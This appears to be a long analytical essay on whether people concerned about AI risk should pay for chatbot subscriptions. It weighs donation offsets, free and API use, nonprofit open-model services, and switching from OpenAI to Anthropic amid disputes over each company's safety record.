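*AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) gives an idea of how small *m* could be. It models what would happen if the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders gave away large parts of their wealth. In the main scenario, $6.84 billion is available for AI safety in 2028, but the field can use only $0.92 billion of it well, or about 13%. If an extra dollar today had the same chance of being useful, the $5.55 offset would become $41 a year. Matching the subscription dollar for dollar would be right if an extra dollar bought only 2.3% as much as an average one. TheoC thought even dollar-for-dollar matching was too low, which would require a still smaller percentage.

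Taken strictly, the scenario is even worse for offsets, because once the field has all the money it can use, an extra dollar buys nothing that year and no donation is large enough. The money is added to a backlog that, in the scenario, reaches about $20 billion by 2032, and the field can't use a full year's funding until 2033. A donor who expects dangerous AI before then can't expect a donation to offset any of the harm from their subscription in time.

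But Chuzeville's model is a scenario, not a forecast, and its limit on how much money the field can use well may be too low. Manifund's total for 2026 is already twice the model's limit for 2028. Manifund and Chuzeville may define AI safety differently, or funders may be spending faster than they can spend well.

Donations can also help with a shortage of people. EA Funds, which runs several grantmaking funds, argued in August 2026 that AI safety mainly lacks organisations and founders. More people would try to found an organisation if they could count on early funding, and whether a pilot project happens often depends on a first grant of $25,000. BlueDot Impact, which trains people to work on AI safety, had made 1,276 grants by November, averaging about $7,200. Thirty subscribers matching their subscription fees dollar for dollar for a year could fund one grant of that average size. If each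 subscriber gave $5.55 instead, it would take about 1,300 of them.

### Why AI safety, and why tie it to the subscription?

Ladish raised the usual objection from effective altruists before anyone else did, which is that people should spend the money they set aside for doing good where it does the most good. If they have caused harm, they can set aside more, but they have no reason to spend it on the problem they contributed to. Somebody who thinks malaria nets save the most lives should buy nets, even if they are making up for a ChatGPT subscription. Ladish called this "a decently good point", but answered that it overlooks the value of coordination.

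The objection doesn't change where people donate if they already think AI safety is the best use of their money. But it matters whether they give more than before. A donor who gives MIRI $1,000 a year and starts calling $240 of it an offset is still giving the same amount. Dickens, who had donated a lot to AI safety the year before without calling any of it an offset, planned to give an additional $240.

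The low cost of the offset makes the objection stronger. If $5.55 cancels the harm from a year of ChatGPT, a $240 donation does 43 times as much good as the subscription does harm, and is worth making whether or not the donor subscribes. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, made a similar point in Ladish's thread. Nanda thought that tracking such minor harms caused more stress than it was worth, and that even people who don't work on AI risk would do far more good by donating to the LTFF than through their choice of chatbot.

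A pledge of $5.55 also weakens Ladish's coordination argument, because it is too small to persuade anyone. Donating a dollar for each dollar spent on a subscription makes more sense as a gesture than as compensation. Nanda doubted that the average person who sets an example wins over more than about five others. Ladish's $480 over two years would become $2,880 if five others gave the same amount and would not have donated otherwise.

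### Whether large funders leave anything to pay for

A small donor may only be paying for something a large funder would have covered. The donation then frees some of the large funder's money for its next-best project, which may be much less useful or not about AI at all. Coefficient alone expects to give as much this year as four million subscribers would if each matched $240 in subscription fees with a donation. The Long-Term Future Fund's lead manager noted in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026) that few others funded AI safety when the fund started in 2017, but that several now make large numbers of grants for the same kinds of work.

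The remaining funding gaps are mostly among small and new projects. According to EA Funds, many institutional funders don't make grants as small as $25,000. Manifund described a $1 million round that ended in July, in which reviewers endorsed 91 of 581 applications but only 33 projects received money. Some work is also time-sensitive. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, argued in 2026 that nonprofits helping the European Union's AI Office enforce its safety standards needed money before an August deadline.

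An individual will struggle to find such projects, which is why both low estimates named a fund. But the LTFF closed in August. EA Funds started the Transformative AI Fund in its place, with about $1 million and a new team, and hoped to raise several times more. Giving What We Can, which recommends charities to donors, decided it couldn't rely on its evaluation of the old fund to judge the new one. Anyone following the 2024 advice now has to choose a recipient again, which could easily take more effort than a $10 donation is worth.

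### Paying for permission

Offsets can also look like a licence to do wrong. Hartree's second thought about someone who made an offset would be "uh oh", because that person thought it was a good idea to talk about ethical offsetting. Dickens wondered whether people should follow a rule against doing bad things even if they offset them, and remained undecided about whether offsetting makes sense.

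The objection is most convincing when one person suffers the harm and another gets the benefit. A driver who injures a pedestrian can't make it right by paying for a stranger's operation. Existential risk affects everybody, so if the donation lowers the risk by as much as the subscription raises it, nobody is left in more danger. But a subscriber can be much surer that OpenAI got the $20 than that the donation made anyone safer.

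There is also a practical risk that someone who believes donating $5.55 a year cancels out a subscription may feel free to upgrade to the $200-a-month plan, since the same formula puts the donation for that plan at only $55.50 a year. Ladish would presumably reply that most people pay for such plans and donate nothing. That is true, but if the offset persuades someone to subscribe, the fair comparison is with not subscribing.

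Somebody in the EA Forum thread about the $10 donation suggested that, instead of customers donating to a charity, labs could add a checkbox that reserved their payments for safety research. The proposer thought there was some chance that Anthropic would do it. The person who had started the thread loved the idea, but guessed that perhaps 100 people would care. At $20 a month, they would pay $24,000 a year in total, and a lab that already spent more than that on safety could honour their requests without changing its budget.

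## Using the models while paying less or nothing

People who donate to offset a subscription still pay the lab the full $20. Many people in the threads would rather pay less or nothing and still use a chatbot.

### What a free account gives OpenAI

Andreas Jessen, who had no ChatGPT subscription to cancel, asked in Laing's February 2026 thread whether giving up the free version would hurt OpenAI or help it. OpenAI would spend less on answering his questions, but investors might lose confidence in a company that was losing users. Laing guessed that the effect on investors mattered more. Michael Dickens was unsure but leaned the same way, because he thought OpenAI's user numbers, which help it raise money, were more important at the time than the profit it lost on free users.

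Ebenezer Dukakis pointed out that somebody with a free account and an ad blocker costs OpenAI money and brings in none. On this view, people should boycott whatever earns OpenAI revenue, but not necessarily everything it offers. Dukakis also replied to Dickens that free users lower the share of users who pay, which could make it harder for OpenAI to raise money.

The effects that Dickens and Dukakis describe can cancel out exactly. ChatGPT has about 1.2 billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, and about 100 million paying subscribers, or 8.33% of users. Suppose another 12 million people open free accounts and never pay. The number of users rises by 1% and the share who pay falls to 8.25%, but OpenAI still has 100 million subscribers. An investor who cares only about subscribers should ignore the new accounts. They help OpenAI raise money only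 if investors expect some of those people to pay later, or expect OpenAI to earn money from them in another way.

OpenAI now earns money from free users. On 9 February 2026 it began showing ads in the United States to people on the free plan and on Go, a cheaper subscription. Those two plans had more than 90% of ChatGPT's users, according to Neowin's *OpenAI starts testing ads in ChatGPT in the U.S*. OpenAI explained in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) that the money would support free access and help it keep making its models more capable. Worried users who move to the free plan are trying to avoid funding more capable models.

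So far, ads earn OpenAI little per user. By the end of August, they were bringing in $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). That is about $1 a year for each of its billion weekly users, compared with $240 from a standard subscriber. An American who has seen ads since February probably brings in more than average, and someone in a country where ads started in October brings in less.

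A dollar a year in advertising may not cover the cost of serving an active user. Suppose someone sends ten messages a day, and the model reads 1,000 tokens and writes 300 for each. At the GPT-5 API prices listed by Willison (2025), $1.25 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, that would cost about $16 a year. OpenAI's own costs are lower than its prices, and free users get a small model, but serving this user would have to cost less than a sixteenth of that figure for $1 to cover it. Dukakis is probably still right that many free users cost OpenAI more than they bring in, though active users also see more ads than average.

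People who don't want to give OpenAI even the dollar can turn ads off without an ad blocker. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* explains that free users can choose a version with no ads, fewer messages and no access to some tools, such as image generation. Fewer messages also cost OpenAI less, so this option suits people who want to avoid giving the company money better than people who want to raise its costs.

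### What happens to the user's data

In 2024, adekcz advised readers to give up the free version too, because their data might be worth more to OpenAI than the subscription money. This is unlikely to be true of the average user. ChatGPT has about 1.1 billion users who don't pay. If each user's data were worth $240 a year, the price of a subscription, the total would be $264 billion, more than five times OpenAI's revenue. A researcher who asks difficult questions and corrects the answers may provide better training material than most people do, but adekcz didn't estimate how much better.

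OpenAI trains on conversations from free accounts by default, but Engadget's *ChatGPT* (2026) explains that users can opt out by turning off "Improve the model for everyone" in the data settings. One person in the May 2024 thread *What would stop you from paying for an LLM?* warned that free tools might train on private work, but thought that contributing training data did little to speed up AI.

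A commenter called Dandré worried that OpenAI could sell personal information from free users' chats to other companies. OpenAI promises never to sell user data to advertisers, and gives them only totals such as the number of views and clicks. But it uses the current conversation to choose which ad to show.

### What the user gives up

In August, OpenAI gave free users unlimited text chats with GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model in its family at the time. Subscribers got the larger GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that, on financial, medical and legal questions, answers containing a factual error were 62% less common with Luna than with an earlier model, and 68% less common with Sol.

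Someone who mostly asks questions therefore loses little by cancelling. Someone who delegates work loses more, because free accounts limit file uploads, Deep Research and OpenAI's programming agent, Codex. The productivity argument is strongest for tools like these.

The Go plan is a poor compromise for someone who wants to withhold money from OpenAI. It costs $8 a month, as Willison noted when it reached the United States, so a subscriber who switches from Plus pays 60% less. But when OpenAI introduced Luna, it made the model the default for both Go and free accounts. Go subscribers also see ads, as free users do, so they pay $96 a year mostly for looser limits.

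### Paying by the message

When Peter McCluskey cancelled ChatGPT in June 2024, one reader recommended using the API, which cost far less than a subscription for typical chat use. Another thought this was much better than giving up the models, because the user would keep most of the benefit while OpenAI lost most of the value. OpenAI had a web page, the API playground, where people could chat without writing code. A third reader had considered the API but stayed with ChatGPT Plus, which could also run code, read PDFs, make images and use customised versions of the chatbot.

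Whether the API is still cheaper depends on the model and on how much it writes. The table below gives the cost of a 30-day month if the model reads 2,000 tokens for each message, including the earlier conversation, and writes a 500-token answer. The last row adds 2,000 tokens of reasoning, because many models now reason in writing before they answer and API customers pay for that text. The GPT-5 prices are from September 2025, and the Claude Fable 5.2 prices are the current $8 and $40 per million tokens.

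| Messages | GPT-5 (2025 prices) | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 a day | $1.13 | $5.40 |
| 20 a day | $4.50 | $21.60 |
| 20 a day, with reasoning | $16.50 | $69.60 |

The 2024 advice still works for light users. Someone who sends Fable 5.2 five short messages a day through the API pays Anthropic $5.40 a month instead of $20. The saving disappears at about 18 messages a day, or much sooner with long reasoning. The people who save most could also most easily manage with a free account, so the API mainly suits someone who occasionally needs a very good model.

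The advice is wrong for heavy users. If a month of someone's work would cost $69.60 through the API but fits within a $20 plan, they give the lab less money by subscribing.

Labs can limit this saving by restricting what a plan includes. OpenAI recently combined the allowances for ChatGPT and Codex, and one Plus subscriber used a quarter of a five-hour allowance in seven minutes, as TechRadar's *‘I’m already down 25% in seven minutes!’* reports. On 10 September, OpenAI paused new sign-ups for the $200 plan, so subscribers could no longer move up to it, according to OpenAI's *Canceling your ChatGPT subscription*. Anyone who needed more was left with the $100 plan or the API, and both could mean paying OpenAI several times as much as before.

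### Waiting for the fourth generation

The LessWrong user who planned to pay OpenAI only from its fourth generation of services, counting GPT-4 as the first, compared the company to Apple. The user thought each major launch between the first Macintosh and the iMac had been about equally important to Apple's eventual success, even though the iMac was a vastly better computer. If OpenAI also needed four equally important generations to become very successful, skipping the first three would withhold 75% of one customer's support. After those three, the user expected OpenAI to be so successful that their own actions could no longer affect it.

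The plan depends heavily on the generations being equally important. The table shows how much support a person withholds under three assumptions.

| Importance of each generation | Pay from the second | Pay from the third | Pay from the fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| One-fifth of the one before | 80% | 96% | 99% |
| Twice the one before | 7% | 20% | 47% |

A fee's importance might depend on its share of the company's revenue. If OpenAI's revenue grew fivefold with each generation of models, the same $20 would be one-fifth as large a share each time. Somebody who believed this could have skipped GPT-4, started paying with GPT-5 and still withheld 80% of the support they would otherwise have given. Waiting longer would mean giving up a lot of useful work to withhold very little more.

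But a person worried about extinction may think that later payments do more harm, because they fund the models most likely to be dangerous. If paying for each generation does twice as much harm as paying for the one before, someone who starts paying at the fourth avoids less than half of the harm their payments would have done. The Apple comparison doesn't address this objection, because Apple's later computers weren't more dangerous than its earlier ones.

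The GPT-4 generation lasted 29 months, until August 2025, and subscribing throughout would have cost $580. The GPT-5 generation lasted only about a year. OpenAI is now on its third generation and struggling to fill a funding round, so its customers will still matter by the fourth unless the company changes a lot.

### Staying with an old model

In July 2025, the forum user Jacob1 asked whether using only older versions of ChatGPT was right in principle, whether it was possible and how much computing power it would take. One person replied that it was a great strategy, because older models are much less efficient and using them would also waste the labs' computing power. GPT-3 Da Vinci was much more expensive than its successor, which suggests that some early models were much less efficient. Jacob1 wasn't sure whether the strategy might be counterproductive.

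The main practical obstacle is that companies withdraw old models. Engadget's *How to cancel your ChatGPT subscription (and why you might want to)* notes that OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. That was 21 months after its release, and anyone still using it had to switch to a newer model or leave. In August, free accounts offered only one model. So using an old version of ChatGPT can delay a person's demand for newer models by a year or two, but only until OpenAI withdraws the old one.

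A company can't withdraw a model that someone has already downloaded. The memory needed to run the model depends on its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. A common compressed format uses half a byte per parameter, so a model with 8 billion parameters needs about 4 gigabytes, which an ordinary laptop can provide. A model with a trillion parameters needs about 500 gigabytes, far more than most home computers have.

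### Selling access to open models

Most people who want an open-weight model would therefore need someone else to run it. Adekcz suggested paying smaller companies such as Phind, which used models like Meta's Llama to make a product mainly for programmers. Adekcz thought such companies had no great AI ambitions and were just making good use of what the big developers had released.

In the EA Forum thread that also produced the $10 donation, Jacob Watts suggested that an AI safety organisation could run Llama or Qwen, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and use the profits to help with safety. It could charge the $15 to $25 a month that customers might otherwise pay a lab. Dukakis made a similar proposal in Laing's thread on 27 February 2026, for a nonprofit competitor to ChatGPT that would use open models and donate its surplus to alignment research. Another user, SamiM, joked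 that they could call it OpenAI, which also began as a nonprofit, but thought that switching to Claude would be cheaper.

Watts admitted not knowing the costs. Suppose, for illustration, that each subscriber pays $20 a month and $6 goes on computing and card fees, leaving $168 a year per subscriber. If staff and other fixed costs come to $500,000 a year, the nonprofit breaks even at about 3,000 subscribers. With 10,000, it would have $1.18 million a year for safety research. If those 10,000 people instead kept their existing subscriptions and donated the same amount, they would raise $2.4 million a year, but they would pay twice as much and the labs would still receive $2.4 million.

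It isn't clear that 3,000 people would sign up. Watts thought that only some people would care about having a cleaner conscience, and only a little. SamiM suspected that many people interested in boycotting ChatGPT disliked language models in general, because of their effects on artists or their use of water. Those people wouldn't want a nonprofit chatbot either.

The customers would probably get a slightly worse model. METR's time horizons are doubling every 3.6 months, so if the best open model is three months behind the best closed ones, it could handle tasks a little over half as long, about 15 hours instead of 27. The difference would hardly matter to someone drafting emails, but it could matter a lot to a researcher who relies on agents.

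Watts was betting that staying a little behind the best models would remain much cheaper than building them. Watts recognised that the gap might widen if AI began to speed up its own development, but doubted that it would, because so many mediocre companies were offering products of similar quality. If the gap is only about three months, Watts has been right so far.

Using open models still gives some support to AI development. The developer receives no fee, but a popular service built on its models shows investors and other customers that they are useful. The nonprofit would also have to rent chips, probably from a cloud company, and the cloud providers Amazon, Google and Microsoft all develop their own AI models.

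Some members of the community don't want companies to release strong open models. One LessWrong commenter would wait about ten years, or until there was a reliable way to monitor their use. The commenter feared that a model could put together dangerous information now scattered across thousands of papers, a task almost nobody has the time and skill to do. A nonprofit that runs open models would give their developers a reason to release the next one, even if it only ran models anyone could already download.

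Watts worried that selling a chatbot might corrupt an existing safety organisation over time, so thought a new one might be better. To avoid advancing AI, the new organisation could improve the chatbot's interface but probably not its scaffolding, the software around a model that helps it carry out longer tasks. A nonprofit that followed this rule would have trouble attracting researchers, since agents depend on scaffolding.

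The checkbox suggested in the same thread would reserve a customer's payments to a lab for safety research. It avoids these difficulties because customers keep the lab's best model and nobody has to start a new organization. But it could also bring the lab more business. Watts called it a "killer feature" that would certainly win their $20 a month. Even if the lab spent the whole fee on safety research, it would have another subscriber to show investors.

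If a lab already planned to spend $100 million a year on safety, about 417,000 customers paying $240 a year would have to tick the box before it had to spend more. The lab could instead promise to add every reserved fee to a safety budget it had already published, so that even one customer's fee would increase it. Customers would then need to agree with the lab about what counts as safety research, because training a model to follow instructions more reliably, for example, can make it safer but also makes it easier to sell.

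## Moving the money from OpenAI to Anthropic

A worried subscriber can also keep spending $20 a month but switch to another company. In May and June 2024, OpenAI gave people reasons to leave just as Claude became good enough to replace ChatGPT, and people who had argued about whether to pay for AI began to argue about which company to choose.

### What happened at OpenAI

In 2023 OpenAI set up a superalignment team, led by Jan Leike and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, and promised it 20% of the company's computing power. Both leaders left in mid-May 2024, and OpenAI closed the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had struggled to get enough computing power for its research.

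OpenAI said its other research teams would carry on the work. Sam Altman, the chief executive, agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do, and its president, Greg Brockman, wrote that it was willing to delay releases over safety. Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) noted that Google and Meta had also spread their safety staff across other teams, so the closure alone didn't prove neglect. The broken promise about computing is better evidence of neglect. Five people familiar with the team's work backed Leike's account to Fortune (2024) and said the shortage had become worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other directors fired Altman, who soon returned.

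*Articles about recent OpenAI departures*, a round-up on the EA Forum, lists eight people who left, including Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance and quit after losing trust in the leadership's ability to handle very powerful AI responsibly. In August, Fortune (2024) named eight more, including another co-founder, John Schulman.

The journalist Kelsey Piper then revealed what OpenAI asked departing employees to sign. Many employees earned more in profit participation units, which entitle the holder to a share of the company's profits, than in salary. Their original paperwork said that anyone who left had to sign a "general release" within 60 days or lose their units, including those they had already earned. A general release is normally just a promise not to sue, but OpenAI's version also forbade former employees to criticise the company for the rest of their lives. Piper wrote that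 even admitting the agreement existed would break it (quoted in Willison, 2024). People who signed could still be prevented from selling their units, because sales took place only at events OpenAI ran, and the company could exclude them.

Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity (units they had already earned). *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes him as saying he hadn't known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. On 23 May the company released most former employees from the ban on criticism and apologised, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024).

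These agreements made it harder for customers to judge OpenAI, because a former employee who said nothing might have been content or protecting millions of dollars. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a LessWrong post, estimated that more than 500 people might have signed, of whom only five had publicly said they had been released. Its list of former staff includes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and people who went on to evaluate AI models for governments.

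In June, current and former employees published a letter asking for the right to warn the public. Kokotajlo, one of the organisers, accused OpenAI of "recklessly racing" to build AI as capable as people. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found only one specific complaint behind the accusation, which was that some staff believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing. Microsoft denied this. Platformer suggested that the agreements might explain why the employees gave so few specifics.

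### The cancellations of May and June 2024

*What would stop you from paying for an LLM?* gives an extreme case and asks whether readers would still pay Altman $20 a month if he announced that OpenAI was racing ahead and wouldn't worry about safety at all.

Robert Cousineau had already stopped paying that week, while thinking about Leike's and Kokotajlo's departures. Cousineau had previously reasoned that $20 a month was probably fine, because smarter people with similar views knew far more about OpenAI and didn't think it was a horrible place. Once those people had sounded "the best alarm they reasonably know how to", Cousineau thought it right to listen.

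This is a sensible way for an outsider to decide, because it takes minutes and uses knowledge that customers can't get for themselves. But it only works if insiders can speak freely, and customers who use it also have to listen to warnings from insiders at other labs.

In a post on 20 May, adekcz relied more on the order of events. OpenAI created the superalignment team while its board included people who worried about safety. Those people lost their seats after the failed attempt to remove Altman, and the team ended six months later. Adekcz suggested a cynical reading, that the team had existed only because of a temporary balance of power. Adekcz argued that OpenAI no longer had even "plausible deniability" about safety, so people who feared advanced AI should stop paying it. After moving to Claude, adekcz promised to leave Anthropic too if it fell short.

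In June, Peter McCluskey complained about OpenAI's exit agreements and Altman's honesty in *Boycott OpenAI*, a post on his blog Bayesian Investor. He held AI companies to a higher standard than most because they might gain unusual power. OpenAI had already released most former staff from the agreements by then, but McCluskey wanted clearer reform, such as firing Altman.

McCluskey was mainly addressing people who might go to work for OpenAI. The value of a share depends on trusting the company to treat shareholders fairly, and OpenAI's units gave their owners unusually little protection, so recruits had reason to doubt what the units would be worth. McCluskey thought losing a few good researchers could decide whether OpenAI was the leader in AI five years later or a distant third.

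This is a much better argument than one about lost revenue. Suppose losing a good researcher costs OpenAI $1 million a year. In the worked example for 2026, a ChatGPT subscriber is worth $336 to OpenAI, made up of $240 in fees and about $96 in extra investment. A public warning does more damage than that if it has more than about a one in 3,000 chance of keeping one such researcher away for a year. But most of the damage comes from the warning, which McCluskey could have published while still paying for ChatGPT, although cancelling made it more credible.

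Half of McCluskey's five years have passed, and OpenAI is now second to Anthropic in revenue, though nobody has shown that forum posts contributed to this.

One reader of *Boycott OpenAI* didn't think customers should be choosing between labs, because the public shouldn't have to guess which developer is most responsible. The reader recommended writing to politicians in favour of reasonable regulation instead. Another pointed out that people have more influence at work than at home. If a manager is thinking of buying subscriptions for a team, an employee can suggest a different company. For a team of 50 on a standard plan, switching would move $12,000 a year.

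### When Claude caught up

Far fewer people would have switched if Claude had been bad. Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in March 2024. One LessWrong user switched when Opus scored about as well as OpenAI's model on most benchmarks, because the remaining gap in performance seemed small enough to accept. A reader of adekcz's post who used chatbots mainly for writing found Opus often better than GPT-4. Another, who was paying both companies, thought it would be easy to keep Claude and switch to a free ChatGPT account, but would miss being able to customise the chatbot.

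Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out the same week as *Boycott OpenAI*, and a commenter noted that the model appeared to beat GPT-4o on most benchmarks. Somebody who tried Claude because of McCluskey's post came to prefer it. In July, *OpenAI boycott revisit* argued that switching was easy and Sonnet was better.

For someone who uses a chatbot for work, model quality matters far more than the fee. If a researcher costs $150,000 a year to employ and a worse model makes them 1% less productive, switching costs $1,500 a year, more than six times the price of the subscription. In 2023, switching from OpenAI to Anthropic might have meant a loss like that. By the summer of 2024, many users could expect to lose almost nothing, so even weak evidence that Anthropic was the better company was enough to justify moving. McCluskey thought Anthropic was "a good deal more ethical than OpenAI" but admitted having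 too little evidence to say more.

### What a switcher has to believe

Someone who switches for safety reasons has to believe that Anthropic behaves better than OpenAI and will keep doing so for long enough to matter. They also have to believe that their money does less harm at Anthropic, or even does some good.

The table below shows why the last of these matters so much. It uses the same 2026 example, in which a year's subscription brings OpenAI $336, including extra capital from investors, and brings Anthropic $480. A harm of $240 in the table means the harm done by giving OpenAI $240.

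| Effect of a dollar at Anthropic | Keep ChatGPT | Switch to Claude | Pay neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| As harmful as at OpenAI | $336 | $480 | $0 |
| Half as harmful | $336 | $240 | $0 |
| Harmless | $336 | $0 | $0 |
| Does a quarter as much good as OpenAI's does harm | $336 | −$120 | $0 |

If a dollar does equal harm at either company, switching is worse than staying, because this year Anthropic turned each subscription into more capital. Switching reduces the harm only if a dollar at Anthropic does less than 70% as much damage. (Anthropic won't list on the stock market every year. In a year when it raised nothing from investors, a dollar there could be up to 1.4 times as harmful and switching would still help.)

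The table also shows that Anthropic being less harmful than OpenAI isn't enough reason to pay Anthropic rather than nobody. The subscriber also needs either a worthwhile productivity gain or a belief that Anthropic's growth is good for the world. In 2024, most people who switched compared Claude only with ChatGPT.

### Does Anthropic behave better?

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI after a dispute with its executives, and many people in the AI safety community still trust Anthropic more. When someone on the EA Forum asked why the movement was friendly with a company that might contribute to extinction, a reply in *Opinionated take on EA and AI Safety* said many people think Anthropic is less likely than other labs to kill everyone.

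In the summer of 2024, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish confirmed that Anthropic, too, had routinely included bans on criticism in severance agreements, and said it was removing them. McCandlish wrote that Anthropic had never threatened anyone's vested equity and that anyone who had signed was free to mention it, but regretted that some agreements had been "unclear on this point". A LessWrong user called this a straightforward lie, because the agreements they knew of plainly forbade signers to mention them. A former employee confirmed having signed one. Threatening to take back equity is worse, since it could cost someone millions of dollars they had already earned. Even so, customers who had switched to Anthropic because OpenAI silenced its former staff were now using a company that had also silenced some former staff.

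In late 2025 Mikhail Samin, an AI safety advocate, published the most detailed case against trusting Anthropic. His most serious charge concerns private assurances from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the company would not push the frontier of AI capabilities. The early investor Dustin Moskovitz took these as a commitment, as did the writer Gwern after a long conversation with Amodei in October 2022. Gwern understood that Anthropic would build leading models for safety research but release only "second-best" ones, to avoid provoking its rivals. Samin reports that Nishad Singh, a former executive of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which also invested in Anthropic, had the same impression.

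Anthropic itself said that Claude 3 Opus pushed the frontier, and by Samin's account the company broke its word by releasing the model. This is awkward for people who switched that spring, because the same model made it easy to leave OpenAI for a company they trusted more. If Anthropic had kept to second-best models, switchers would have had to give up some quality to support it.

Several Anthropic employees told another LessWrong user that this had never been an explicit commitment, only the company's strategy at the time. That could be true, since none of the investors has produced a written promise. But three people separately formed the same belief. The user who spoke to the employees thought that misleading a major investor, even by accident, was serious for a company building dangerous technology.

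Samin also accuses Anthropic of trying to weaken or block safety laws, including California's SB 1047, while presenting itself as a supporter of oversight. In an earlier argument about this, an employee of an AI lab distinguished between requiring every company to have a safety policy and writing the details of that policy into law. The employee had supported SB 1047 but thought making the ideas of 2023 compulsory would have been a serious mistake. That is a fair defence of opposing detailed rules, but it doesn't explain why, if Samin is right, Anthropic also opposed independent agencies and protections for whistleblowers.

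An employee who joined Anthropic in 2021 defended the company against another critical post, which accused its leading researchers of speeding up AI. The employee wrote that the post was one-sided and that many of its factual claims were wrong. They still thought Anthropic was an extraordinarily good way to help AI go well, and said they would otherwise have quit and spoken out years ago. They had written down what would make them leave, such as a severe violation of the company's safety policy, and had decided not to count their pay as a reason to stay. But they had no time for a detailed reply, and part of their case relied on information they couldn't publish. An outsider using Cousineau's method can count this employee as an insider who hasn't sounded an alarm, but the reply doesn't address Samin's charge about the broken promise.

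### Will the difference last?

OpenAI had also once looked trustworthy to people who worried about safety. A nonprofit controlled it, and it promised computing power to its superalignment team, but that promise lasted less than a year. Customers who moved to Anthropic were relying on similar promises.

The most important of these is its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which describes the safeguards Anthropic intends to adopt as its models become more dangerous. Samin says the company quietly removed parts of it, including a commitment to plan for pauses in development. Anthropic later released a third version, and a LessWrong user asked the employee who had promised to quit over a severe violation what would count as one if the company could change the policy whenever it became too difficult to keep. A company should be able to correct a bad rule, but if it can drop any rule that slows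 it down, the policy gives customers little assurance about how it will behave under pressure.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an independent research group, is quoted in the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* accusing Anthropic of dropping the "veneer of safety" it had used in its marketing. She thinks Anthropic has focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on today's errors and misuse, so her criticism would not persuade most people in this debate to cancel their subscriptions.

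Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of its directors and is meant to keep the company to its mission. Samin doubts that the trust's directors can fire the chief executive, because an investor agreement that might prevent this is not public. Samin also found little sign that Reed Hastings, whom the trust appointed, cares about existential risk. Other critics accept that the trust formally controls these appointments but think the leadership has a lot of influence in practice. Samin concludes that people should treat Anthropic as an ordinary frontier lab unless its governance becomes much stronger.

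Investors also put pressure on Anthropic. When the company was considering money from Gulf states, Amodei admitted that the hope of future investment would give such investors some soft power. He thought Anthropic could raise many billions without agreeing to their other requests, and should then resist pressure from them. Now that Anthropic is listed, it also has to keep the interest of shareholders who may have no opinion about AI safety.

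A subscriber can cancel if the company gets worse, as adekcz promised to do, and monthly plans make that easy. But cancelling doesn't recover the money already paid. If Anthropic turns out to be as reckless as OpenAI, every Claude subscription since 2023 will have helped it grow.

### Does money for Anthropic do any good?

Joe Carlsmith, who spent seven years at Open Philanthropy studying risks from AI, defended Anthropic when he left to work there in late 2025. He thinks the company is net positive in expectation, because a frontier lab can do useful things that outsiders can't, such as setting an example in testing models for danger, publishing credible evidence of danger and supporting good regulation. It seems to him that Anthropic is unusually likely to do these things. He thinks these benefits outweigh the company's part in speeding up AI and making the race worse, and he feels worse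 about the industry when he imagines it without Anthropic.

Carlsmith was less sure of this than he wanted to be. He didn't endorse everything Anthropic had done, was more worried about misaligned AI than he believed its typical employee was, and might have pushed harder for regulation. He also disclosed that he was about to draw a salary from the company.

He also took the job because a safety researcher might do enough good at a harmful company to justify working there. Subscribers can't use this argument, because they provide only money and have no say in how the company spends it. Whether they should pay depends much more directly on whether Anthropic as a whole is good for the world.

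A LessWrong user replying to Samin said the world was spending about $100 million a year on AI safety and $200 billion on making AI more capable. The user argued that a company that added similar amounts to both would therefore speed up safety work far more, in percentage terms. Anthropic doesn't spend similar amounts on both, but on these figures it would need to spend only one dollar on safety for every $2,000 on capabilities to speed up both by the same percentage. Using the larger safety budget ($1.85 billion) and the narrowest capabilities total ($80 billion) from the offset calculations above, it would need to spend about 2.3 cents on safety for each dollar on capabilities.

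Anthropic very likely spends more than that, but OpenAI may too, and it once promised its superalignment team a fifth of its computing power. Since both companies could pass this test, it gives no reason to move a subscription from one to the other. The test also makes sense only if safety spending works. The person arguing the other side thought making a superintelligent AI safe was so much harder than building one that extra safety research would hardly help, and would have shut down both companies that day.

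The post that the Anthropic employee called one-sided, published on both the EA Forum and LessWrong, argued that Anthropic's leading researchers had been "moderate accelerationists" from the beginning. It said they had rapidly scaled up OpenAI's GPT models in the name of safety, then left to start a company that promised to put safety first but competed on capabilities. The author thought each of these had brought dangerous AI so much closer that nothing they did later could make up for it, and saw no breakthrough in safety research that would justify the harm.

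Jaan Tallinn, one of Anthropic's first investors, wrote that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money, so without him and Moskovitz the company would probably have taken money from ordinary venture capitalists. Tallinn spends his returns on AI safety. The other early investors' money may well have been replaceable, but if Anthropic's founders had stayed at OpenAI, there would have been one fewer company in the AI race.

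People were worried about adding a competitor before Claude was released. In *Dear Anthropic people, please don't release Claude*, Miller argued that selling Claude would only make the arms race worse, and that if the purpose was to pay for safety research, Anthropic should say so. Miller later deleted most of the post but still thought somebody needed to make the point. A commenter on the EA Forum suspected that people at Anthropic were already considering this.

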